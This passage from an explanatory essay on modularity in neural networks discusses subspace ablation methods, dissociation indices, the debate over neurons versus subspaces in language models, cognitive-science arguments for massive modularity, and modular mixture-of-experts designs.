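Saha and colleagues look for separate subspaces by transforming a layer's activations and then dividing the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. They allow three kinds of transformation, each more flexible than the last:

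- Permutation: the method can only sort neurons into groups.
- Rotation: it can also mix neurons, as long as the new directions are at right angles.
- Bounded linear map: it can also stretch and skew the space, so the two subspaces need not be at right angles.

Suppose a layer holds the two numbers a + 0.6b and 0.8b. If a is 3 and b is 1, these are 3.6 and 0.8. If we set the second number to zero to remove b, the first stays at 3.6, so later layers receive 3.6 as the value of a instead of 3. No rotation of the axes lets us remove only a by zeroing one coordinate and only b by zeroing the other. But a linear map can convert the two numbers into a and b, and we can then set b to zero and leave a at 3.

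The third level needs a bound on skewing because extreme skewing can turn a small edit into a huge one. If the directions for two functions are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the state (0, 1) equals −100 times the first plus 100 times the second. Removing the first component leaves (100, 1), which might break the network regardless of what the first direction normally does. Saha and colleagues therefore limit the map's condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest. This number is 1 for a rotation and about 200 in this example.

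They score each separation with a dissociation index:

index = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two unintended losses

A negative result counts as zero. They calculated the index for ten small networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour, with a cue that tells them which to report. With the best kind of map, the average accuracies were:

| | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
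| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace ablated | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace ablated | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else ablated | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses average 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones 3.6 and 2.6, which give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. The index can reach 1 in principle, but guessing gives 50% on this task, so the practical maximum is about 0.37. Only the linear maps achieved this separation. Sorting neurons and rotating the space gave an index near zero for every subspace size tested. Removing the remainder lowers accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points (last row), so the tasks also share something.

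### Recurrent networks that seemed to lack modules

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and feed their own activity back in at each step. They trained each network on many simple tasks from neuroscience and compared how much each neuron's activity varied in two of them:

fractional task variance = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

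A neuron scores 1 or −1 if its activity varies in only one of the tasks. Clusters of specialised neurons developed in networks whose neurons turn negative inputs into values at or near zero, but not in networks with tanh neurons, whose activations level off at −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues suggested that "state-space approaches may be more appropriate" for the tanh networks. In 2024 Laura Driscoll and colleagues proposed that such networks have functional structure that is "not aligned to unit axes".

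Saha and colleagues tested this proposal on networks with 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with softplus neurons, which stay close to zero for negative inputs, 74% of neurons varied mainly in one of these two tasks. With tanh neurons, only 30% did. The dissociation index was:

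| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, sorted by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better way to sort the tanh neurons raised their index only to 0.08, so the jump to 0.37 must come from mixing neurons. Smaller differences are weaker evidence, because a search can miss the best solution. This happened with the softplus networks, where the best linear map found scored worse than the best rotation, even though every rotation is also a linear map.

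The contrast probably arises because a softplus neuron can stay near zero throughout a task and so take no part in it, whereas a tanh neuron is most sensitive when its input is near zero. Whatever the cause, the tanh networks show that a lack of specialised neurons is weak evidence against modules.

### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate content and style subspaces in image models. They used photographs redrawn in the styles of different paintings, and trained the maps to put pictures of the same scene close together in one subspace and pictures in the same style close together in the other.

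To test a map, they found each new picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace, divided by that share in the content subspace, so 1 means no separation. In one image transformer, the style ratio was 1.1 when they only sorted the units, 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other families of image model showed the same pattern, but in the ResNets both ratios stayed below 1.3 even with a linear map.

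For language models, the maps had to separate grammar from meaning. The training data paired each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammatical structure but different words. The grammar score is the difference between the grammar and meaning subspaces' accuracy at finding sentences with matching grammar, divided by the grammar subspace's accuracy. For Pythia 410M, a small open model, the grammar score was 0.33 for sorted units, 0.85 after a rotation and 0.94 after a linear map. The meaning scores were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66.

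These results concern what information each subspace contains, so they are evidence of selectivity. Saha and colleagues did not test whether removing the grammar subspace makes the model write ungrammatical sentences, though they list such behavioural tests as a next step. They also averaged each sentence's activations over all its tokens, which a language model never does itself. Even if the separation is real, the model may not use it.

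### Could a flexible map separate anything?

Suppose we can read a from a layer's activations with one weighted sum and b with another. As long as the two sums are not proportional, we can always build a linear map that has them as its first two coordinates. Setting the first coordinate to zero then erases our reading of a and leaves our reading of b unchanged. If this were enough for a module, a layer from which we could decode a sentence's topic, its tense and the number of commas in it would have a module for each.

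More flexible maps make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if maps can have any complexity, then under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map matches the two. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for choosing the right name in a sentence. Their interventions had the predicted effect 100% of the time, although the models could not do the task. Linear maps, the only kind that Saha and colleagues use, avoid this result, but they can still separate any two things that we can decode in different ways.

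The objection is much weaker against the experiments on recurrent networks, because the effect of an ablation there depends on the rest of the network rather than on a decoder that the researchers trained. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point. So removing a direction from which a variable can be decoded does not always produce a dissociation.

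Saha and colleagues ran several controls to show that their method does not manufacture modules:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Random maps with the same amount of stretching (motion and colour networks) | Index of 0.001, against 0.26 for the learned maps |
| Maps trained on shuffled answers (same networks) | Index of 0.01 |
| Pairs of tasks that share their main computation | Index of at most 0.05 |
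| Shuffled content and style labels (image model) | Both ratios close to 1 |
| Content against category, using stylised digits (image model) | No double dissociation |

The controls with shuffled answers and labels rule out the worst possibility, that the method can separate anything at all. But they don't answer the objection, because the objection concerns things we can decode, and nobody can decode random labels from new data. The category test has a similar weakness, since the exact content of a picture of a digit already determines which digit it shows.

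The pairs of related tasks are the best control. In one pair, the method failed to separate comparing two stimuli from comparing them after a delay, even with the most favourable settings. This is good evidence that the separations in the recurrent networks reflect how those networks work. For the image and language models, a better control would be to repeat the whole procedure on models with random weights, which still pass on a lot of information about their input. If the procedure separated content from style in those models too, the separation would be little evidence of what the trained models had learned. Saha and colleagues' controls do not include this test.

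### When a subspace has an effect of its own

Even an experiment that measures behaviour can mislead if the researcher has searched for the subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one danger, dormant pathways. Suppose a layer holds two values. The first is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but later layers would favour a plural verb if it rose above 0. Patching the whole state from a plural sentence into a singular one changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect. Patching only along the diagonal between the two axes gives (0, 1), and the model switches to the plural verb. The diagonal seems to carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb, although the network never uses it for that.

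In this example, part of the state has a larger effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Here the diagonal contributes 1 and the direction perpendicular to it contributes −1, for a total of 0.

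They often found such excesses in language models. In one small model that had to judge a film review, the answer moved three times as far when they intervened on a learned direction in the last state before the output as when they replaced the entire input. Most of this excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect the network itself produces rather than reward a larger one. They recommend comparing any learned subspace with a patch of the whole state.

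This warning applies in part to Saha and colleagues, who removed subspaces instead of patching them. In the two-number example, removing the diagonal from the state (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), so ablation also changes a number that is normally constant. Saha and colleagues did not train their maps to maximise damage, but they kept the version saved during training that had the best estimated dissociation. Testing on new trials guards against choosing a version that scored well by chance, but it does not rule out a dormant pathway, which would behave the same way on every trial. Comparison with random maps does not rule one out either, because the risk comes from searching for a map, and random maps are not found by searching.

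In any case, a direction may have more than one function. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards one task, and their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt optimised the vectors to produce these effects, so the experiments don't show how a model normally uses its directions. Still, a researcher who tested the first vector at only one strength would have found only one of its four effects.

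### The case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata had helped find the image circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

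Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Jobs that seem unrelated often developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job.

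*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining neurons' outputs instead of the inputs that activate them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

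If this is right, researchers can study neurons directly, but it doesn't follow that neurons are modules for the abilities that psychologists distinguish. The "John" neuron has a clear function, but it is specific to a word and not to a subject, and the model may use it to answer questions about both computer security and the Bible. Ablating it could impair the model's answers to both kinds of question, just as ablating a polysemantic neuron would.

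A single step of computation also involves many neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 models. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if we could describe all these neurons, we would still have to find out which of them work together.

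### Which neurons, and which activations?

The evidence for neurons and the evidence for subspaces mostly concern different parts of a network, so they conflict less than they seem to. Cammarata's neurons are inside the MLPs, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Rotating their activations before that step would change what the network computes. The residual stream has no such step. Apart from some details of rescaling, we could rotate the whole stream, adjust every weight that reads from it or writes to it, and get exactly the same outputs, so we have little reason to expect a feature to line up with a single coordinate of the stream.

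Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accordingly expects superposition in the stream but not among MLP neurons, where it would cause too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) disagree, arguing in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. The tanh networks lack specialised neurons even though each of their neurons has a nonlinear step, so that step alone is not enough to produce specialisation.

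Linsefors also cites a result from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components. In the MLPs of one language model, this method found fewer active components than there are neurons. That is evidence against superposition, because superposition is unnecessary when there are fewer components than neurons. But it doesn't show that the components line up with neurons. The network that opened this section, for example, has two quantities and two neurons, and neither neuron is specific to either quantity.

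In the dispute over language and reasoning, low overlap between neurons is therefore more informative than high overlap. Han and colleagues found that tasks from different domains shared only 3.0% of their most influential MLP neurons, and no rotation is needed to see that separation. If the overlap had been 100%, the tasks could still have used separate subspaces, as a and b do. Researchers could search the same MLP layers for subspaces of the same size, choosing them on some tasks and ablating them on others. If rotation hardly improved the dissociation, neurons would be an adequate level for finding modules in those layers. A large improvement would mean that counting shared neurons exaggerates how much the tasks have in common.

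## Should training be expected to produce modules?

On Davies's Bayesian account, how much a double dissociation should convince us that two systems are separate depends partly on how probable that was beforehand. Several philosophers and psychologists have given general arguments that a mind should consist of modules. If those arguments also apply to trained networks, a claim to have found a module in a language model needs less evidence than it otherwise would.

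### Arguments for massive modularity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument by Cosmides and Tooby in four steps:

1. Natural selection produced the human mind.
2. Our ancestors could survive and reproduce only by solving certain problems again and again, such as finding food and mates.
3. Modular systems solve problems of this kind faster, more efficiently and more reliably, so natural selection would have favoured a mind made of them.
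4. The human mind is therefore probably massively modular.

Critics mostly attack the claim that modular systems do better. The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that a few general-purpose systems might do as well if they had access to a library of specialised programs, the way one cook with recipe books can make as many dishes as a team of specialists.

Most of this, including the objection, also applies to gradient descent. Training takes the place of natural selection, and a language model's training text repeatedly involves grammar, arithmetic and human motives. But the model could store specialised knowledge in its weights and still use many of the same mechanisms on every subject. Llama 3.1 8B does this on a small scale when it reuses its addition neurons for questions about months and hours.

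Carruthers argued that complex organisms evolve in small steps, so natural selection has to be able to improve one part without spoiling the rest. He concluded that a complex organism needs parts that can change separately, and that the same should be true of the mind. Critics reply that many traits can't change separately. The number of lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental mechanisms that make the body symmetrical.

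The argument that evolution favors modules because one can change without disrupting the others is weaker for a neural network. Evolution depends on random mutations, and one that improves vision but harms hearing may die out. Gradient descent calculates how to adjust every weight at once to reduce the total error on a varied batch of text. If a change in one part would upset another, training can adjust both together.

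Carruthers also argued that thinking would take too long if every system could consult everything a person knows. He concluded that the mind must consist of systems with limited access to information, and that such systems are probably modules. Samuels replied that a system can have access to everything without searching all of it. Limited access also wouldn't be enough to make a system a module. For a text of a given length, a transformer performs about the same number of operations whatever the subject and however its parts divide the work, so it doesn't need modules to keep the computation short.

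Fodor objected to massive modularity by raising the input problem. If every system in the mind is specialised, some system has to send each input to the right one. That system has to process inputs of every kind to separate, for example, social problems from mechanical ones, so it can't be specialised itself. In 2005 Clark Barrett answered with an analogy to enzymes, which float among many molecules and bind only to those that fit. Perceptual systems could put their results in a shared workspace, where each module would process only the results that matched its template.

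The residual stream of a transformer closely resembles Barrett's workspace, because a neuron becomes active only when the stream contains a pattern that matches its weights. The input problem therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from having modules. A mixture of experts, however, contains the kind of general-purpose device that Fodor described, because its router has to process every token.

### Modules as a product of development

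In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that infants start with slight biases, such as a tendency to attend to faces and speech, and that modules form gradually as children learn. Adults could then have modules even if natural selection never built any.

Karmiloff-Smith's account also changes how we should interpret selective impairments present from birth. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, often do well on tests of face recognition and badly on spatial tasks. She argued that they recognize faces in an unusual way, relying more on separate features than on how the features are arranged. A normal score on a face recognition test therefore doesn't show that a person has an intact face module.

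This account suits trained networks better than Cosmides and Tooby's or Carruthers's, since any specialisation in a network has to develop. It allows for modules but doesn't predict when they will form, so we need experiments that vary the conditions of learning.

### What makes simulated networks modular

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small circuits of logic gates that had to check whether x differs from y and whether z differs from w. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits became compact but had no clear modules. When the goal alternated every 20 generations between "both pairs differ" and "at least one pair differs", the circuits developed a module for each comparison. Both goals need the same two comparisons, so a modular circuit had to change only its last step.

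A language model is also trained on many problems that share parts. For example, contracts and love letters follow the same grammar. But each update averages over many texts, and the mixture changes little from one update to the next, so training resembles Kashtan and Alon's fixed goal more than their alternating goals. Training a model on one task after another would be closer to the alternating goals.

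Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in 2013 that modules can also evolve under a fixed goal if selection penalizes connections. Their networks received eight pixels as input and had to detect whether both the left half and the right half contained a certain kind of pattern. Networks selected for good performance and few connections became much more modular than networks selected for performance alone. Processing each half separately and combining the results at the end requires the fewest connections.

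The nearest counterpart in ordinary training is weight decay, which pushes every weight towards zero. It usually penalises the squares of the weights, so one weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two weights of 0.5 add only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. It therefore discourages large weights without favouring fewer connections. Pruning is a closer match, and it did separate the wiring in Patil and colleagues' small networks. But both evolutionary simulations concern structural modularity, which Béna and Goodman found does not guarantee that the parts specialise.

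In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues provided more direct evidence about function by training vision networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks developed largely separate systems for the two, although neither the design nor the training required this. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and networks trained only on faces were poor at recognising objects, so the two tasks seem to need different features. Other categories separated to varying degrees. Of these simulations, this one gives the best evidence that ordinary training can produce functional modules, but it also shows that the outcome depends on the tasks.

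Modules may form around computations rather than tasks. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) describes work in which networks trained on many tasks developed modules for computations that several tasks share. Lesioning a module affected only the tasks that used its computation.

Several theorists have tried to work out when neurons will specialise. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, consider networks whose activity uses energy and can never be negative. Whether two variables get separate neurons in these networks depends less on whether the variables are statistically independent than on which combinations of their values occur. Suppose a neuron represents a − b, where both variables run from 0 to 1. The network has to add a constant to keep the neuron's activity from going negative.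 If b can be 1 when a is 0, the constant must be 1, which uses a lot of energy. If b never exceeds a by more than 0.2, a constant of 0.2 is enough, and mixing the variables in one neuron uses much less energy. Two variables can therefore be correlated and still get separate neurons, as long as the extreme combinations sometimes occur.

Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, found that networks developed specialised groups of neurons for complex behaviour, such as responding differently in different contexts, only when their input was low-dimensional (a few numbers could describe it). The residual stream of a language model holds thousands of numbers, so if the result applies to networks that large, it is a reason not to expect specialised neurons there. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated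 regularisation*, trace modular wiring to a training penalty based on a kind of noise in real neurons that increases with their activity. Language model training doesn't normally include such a penalty.

Modules can form without any task to learn. Khona, Chandra and Fiete studied grid cells, which help an animal navigate by firing in a repeating triangular pattern as it moves. These cells form distinct modules, each with its own spacing, although the cells' properties change only gradually across the tissue. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a model in which this kind of smooth gradient and local competition between cells are enough to produce sharp boundaries between modules.

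"Gradient" here means a gradual change across space, not gradient descent. The mechanism can't operate directly in an ordinary transformer, because the neurons in an MLP have no positions in space and so no neighbours. But the result affects how we interpret modules in the brain. If some of them are by-products of how tissue grows, finding a module doesn't show that it makes the brain work better.

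### Do brains and language models point to a general principle?

Han and colleagues found a separation between language and three kinds of reasoning. Because brains and language models both have this separation, the researchers suggest a much broader conclusion, that modularity "may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems". They compare this to convergent evolution. Bats and whales evolved echolocation independently, which is evidence that it solves a problem they both face.

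Comparing brains with language models helps test one explanation of specialisation in the brain, that it saves energy by leaving most neurons inactive at any moment. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, whereas nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons. If the models have specialised neurons anyway, specialisation can arise without a need to save energy. To support the broader conclusion, Han and colleagues need to identify a cause that brains and models share.

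One proposed reason that training might produce modules is that they reduce interference between computations. Near the end of a detective novel, predicting the next word may take deduction, a guess about someone's motives and some idea of how a bullet travels. If the same neurons did all of this, the computations could corrupt one another. Interference could also occur during learning, when an update that improves one ability damages another.

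A single shared weight, w, can show how tasks interfere in learning. Suppose the error on task A is (w − 1)² and the error on task B is (w + 1)². The total error is lowest at w = 0, where each task has an error of 1. If each task had its own weight, both errors could be zero. But if both tasks worked best with w = 1, sharing the weight would add no error, and each task would benefit from the other's training data. Interference is therefore a reason to separate tasks that need different computations, and it favours separating tasks by subject only where different subjects need different computations.

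Interference between tasks is a plausible cause of modules, but it may be weaker in language models than in the classic cases, where networks learned one task after another and forgot the earlier ones. Language models learn mostly from mixed text, so each update depends on many abilities at once. Interference also doesn't explain why training would separate computations into different neurons, because computations in separate subspaces can use the same neurons without interfering.

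Results from Command A+ also fit poorly with the idea that training strongly pushes a model to keep kinds of reasoning apart. When Salomone and colleagues switched off the experts most associated with mathematics, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a test of general reasoning. They suggest that mathematics and general reasoning share machinery, whereas Arabic separates easily because it has its own script and vocabulary. The samples were small, though. The mathematics test had only 25 questions, so a 16-point drop is four questions. Each expert also contains many neurons, which could be more specialised than the expert as a whole.

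Han and colleagues did not train any models, so they could not test whether interference causes the separation. Researchers could test this by training copies of one network on different pairs of tasks, keeping the vocabulary constant. The tasks in some pairs would need conflicting computations, and those in other pairs would need compatible ones. If interference is the cause, separate neurons should develop mainly for the conflicting pairs.

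Han and colleagues also argue that specialisation is a good candidate for a general principle because virtually every healthy human brain has it. But a feature can be universal because everyone inherited it, so this isn't strong evidence. Virtually every healthy human brain also has two hemispheres, yet they cite people who lost one early in life and still developed close to normal abilities. To show that specialisation is needed for intelligence, we would have to find that networks without it do worse.

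### Are language models an independent case?

The comparison with echolocation depends on the two cases having arisen independently, but language models learn from text that people wrote. Proofs, computer programs and gossip appear in different documents and use different words, so a model might develop separate neurons for them because of how people write. Han and colleagues also chose their tasks to represent four human brain networks. They acknowledge that for many of the tasks nobody has checked which network people use.

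In their defence, text doesn't record which neurons people used to produce it, so a network could in principle produce the same text with the same neurons for every subject. Han and colleagues' controls for similarity between prompts also suggest that vocabulary is not the whole explanation, though these controls compared the test prompts, not the training text.

We can see how much independence matters by putting made-up numbers into Bayes' theorem. Suppose a modular language model would be 80% likely if modularity were a general principle of intelligence, and 20% likely if it were not. Finding one would then multiply the odds that the principle is true by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If learning from human text makes a modular model 60% likely even when the principle is false, finding one multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3.

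The objection mainly undermines the inference that any intelligent system would develop these four particular modules. It has less force against the weaker claim that trained networks tend to develop modules of some kind.

Systems that learn from data other than human text would be better evidence. Dobs and colleagues' networks learned from photographs, although people had chosen the categories. Yang and colleagues' recurrent networks learned simple laboratory tasks without any human text, and those with tanh neurons developed no specialised neurons. So if there is a general principle, it can't be that every system with many abilities needs specialised neurons, though it might still concern subspaces.

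These arguments and simulations make it plausible that a language model contains modules, but not so likely that weak evidence should be enough to show it. They also give little reason to expect the modules' boundaries to match human categories.

### Networks built to be modular

Developers can also design modules instead of hoping that training will produce them. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, did this with five small models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of every layer of an existing model to serve as experts, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one expert in each layer.

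The experts first learned from 3,055 worked examples in which another language model had labelled each sentence with the expert that should process it. The router then learned to make these assignments itself while the experts stayed fixed. Finally, the researchers trained the whole model on 939,000 examples without these labels.

The experts largely kept their specialities through this last stage of training, although it did not reward specialisation. So training can preserve modules that it might not have created. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert lowered scores on most tests, as expected, since every question is in words. The experts are specialised, but they are not encapsulated, because each can attend to all the earlier tokens, including those that other experts processed.

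To measure the cost, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the design with an ordinary model and with a model that had experts but no assigned roles. All three received the same amount of further training data. These are the percentages of correct answers for the 3-billion-parameter version:

| Test | Ordinary model | Experts without assigned roles | Experts with assigned roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.0 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
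| Minerva Math (harder mathematics) | 14.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 48.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 44.1 | 42.2 | 42.0 |
| Average | 41.3 | 37.8 | 39.4 |

Splitting the model into experts lowered the average by 3.5 points, and assigning roles to the experts recovered just under half of the loss. In the 1-billion-parameter version, splitting lowered the average from 25.4 to 22.2, and assigning roles brought it back up to 25.1. According to the abstract of the version published in 2026, the design "outperforms or matches comparable baselines". That describes the comparison with unassigned experts fairly well, but the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model did clearly better than the modular one on MMLU and BBH. The modular model also stores four copies of every layer, though each token passes through only one of them.

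This fits earlier experience. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2024) note in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* that modular models with learned routing often do worse than ordinary models with the same number of parameters. Developers have adopted mixtures of experts mainly because using only a few experts per token saves computation.

In return, the design offers control over the model's answers, which become more social when only the social expert is active and more logical when only the logic expert is. The router's choices are also fairly easy to interpret. Its probability of choosing the social expert correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence concerns mental states.

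It isn't clear that the method will work on large models. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test it above 3 billion parameters. When they used the more common kind of expert, which has its own MLP but shares the attention heads, the intended division appeared in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but not in the 3-billion-parameter one.

These models are also useful for testing localizers, because we know where the modules should be. The localizer for difficult tasks correctly favoured the logic expert. The language localizer favoured the language expert in early layers but the world-knowledge expert in later ones. The theory of mind localizer was less successful at picking out the social expert, perhaps because it uses only ten pairs of stories. So when it finds no social module in an ordinary language model, the localizer may be at fault.
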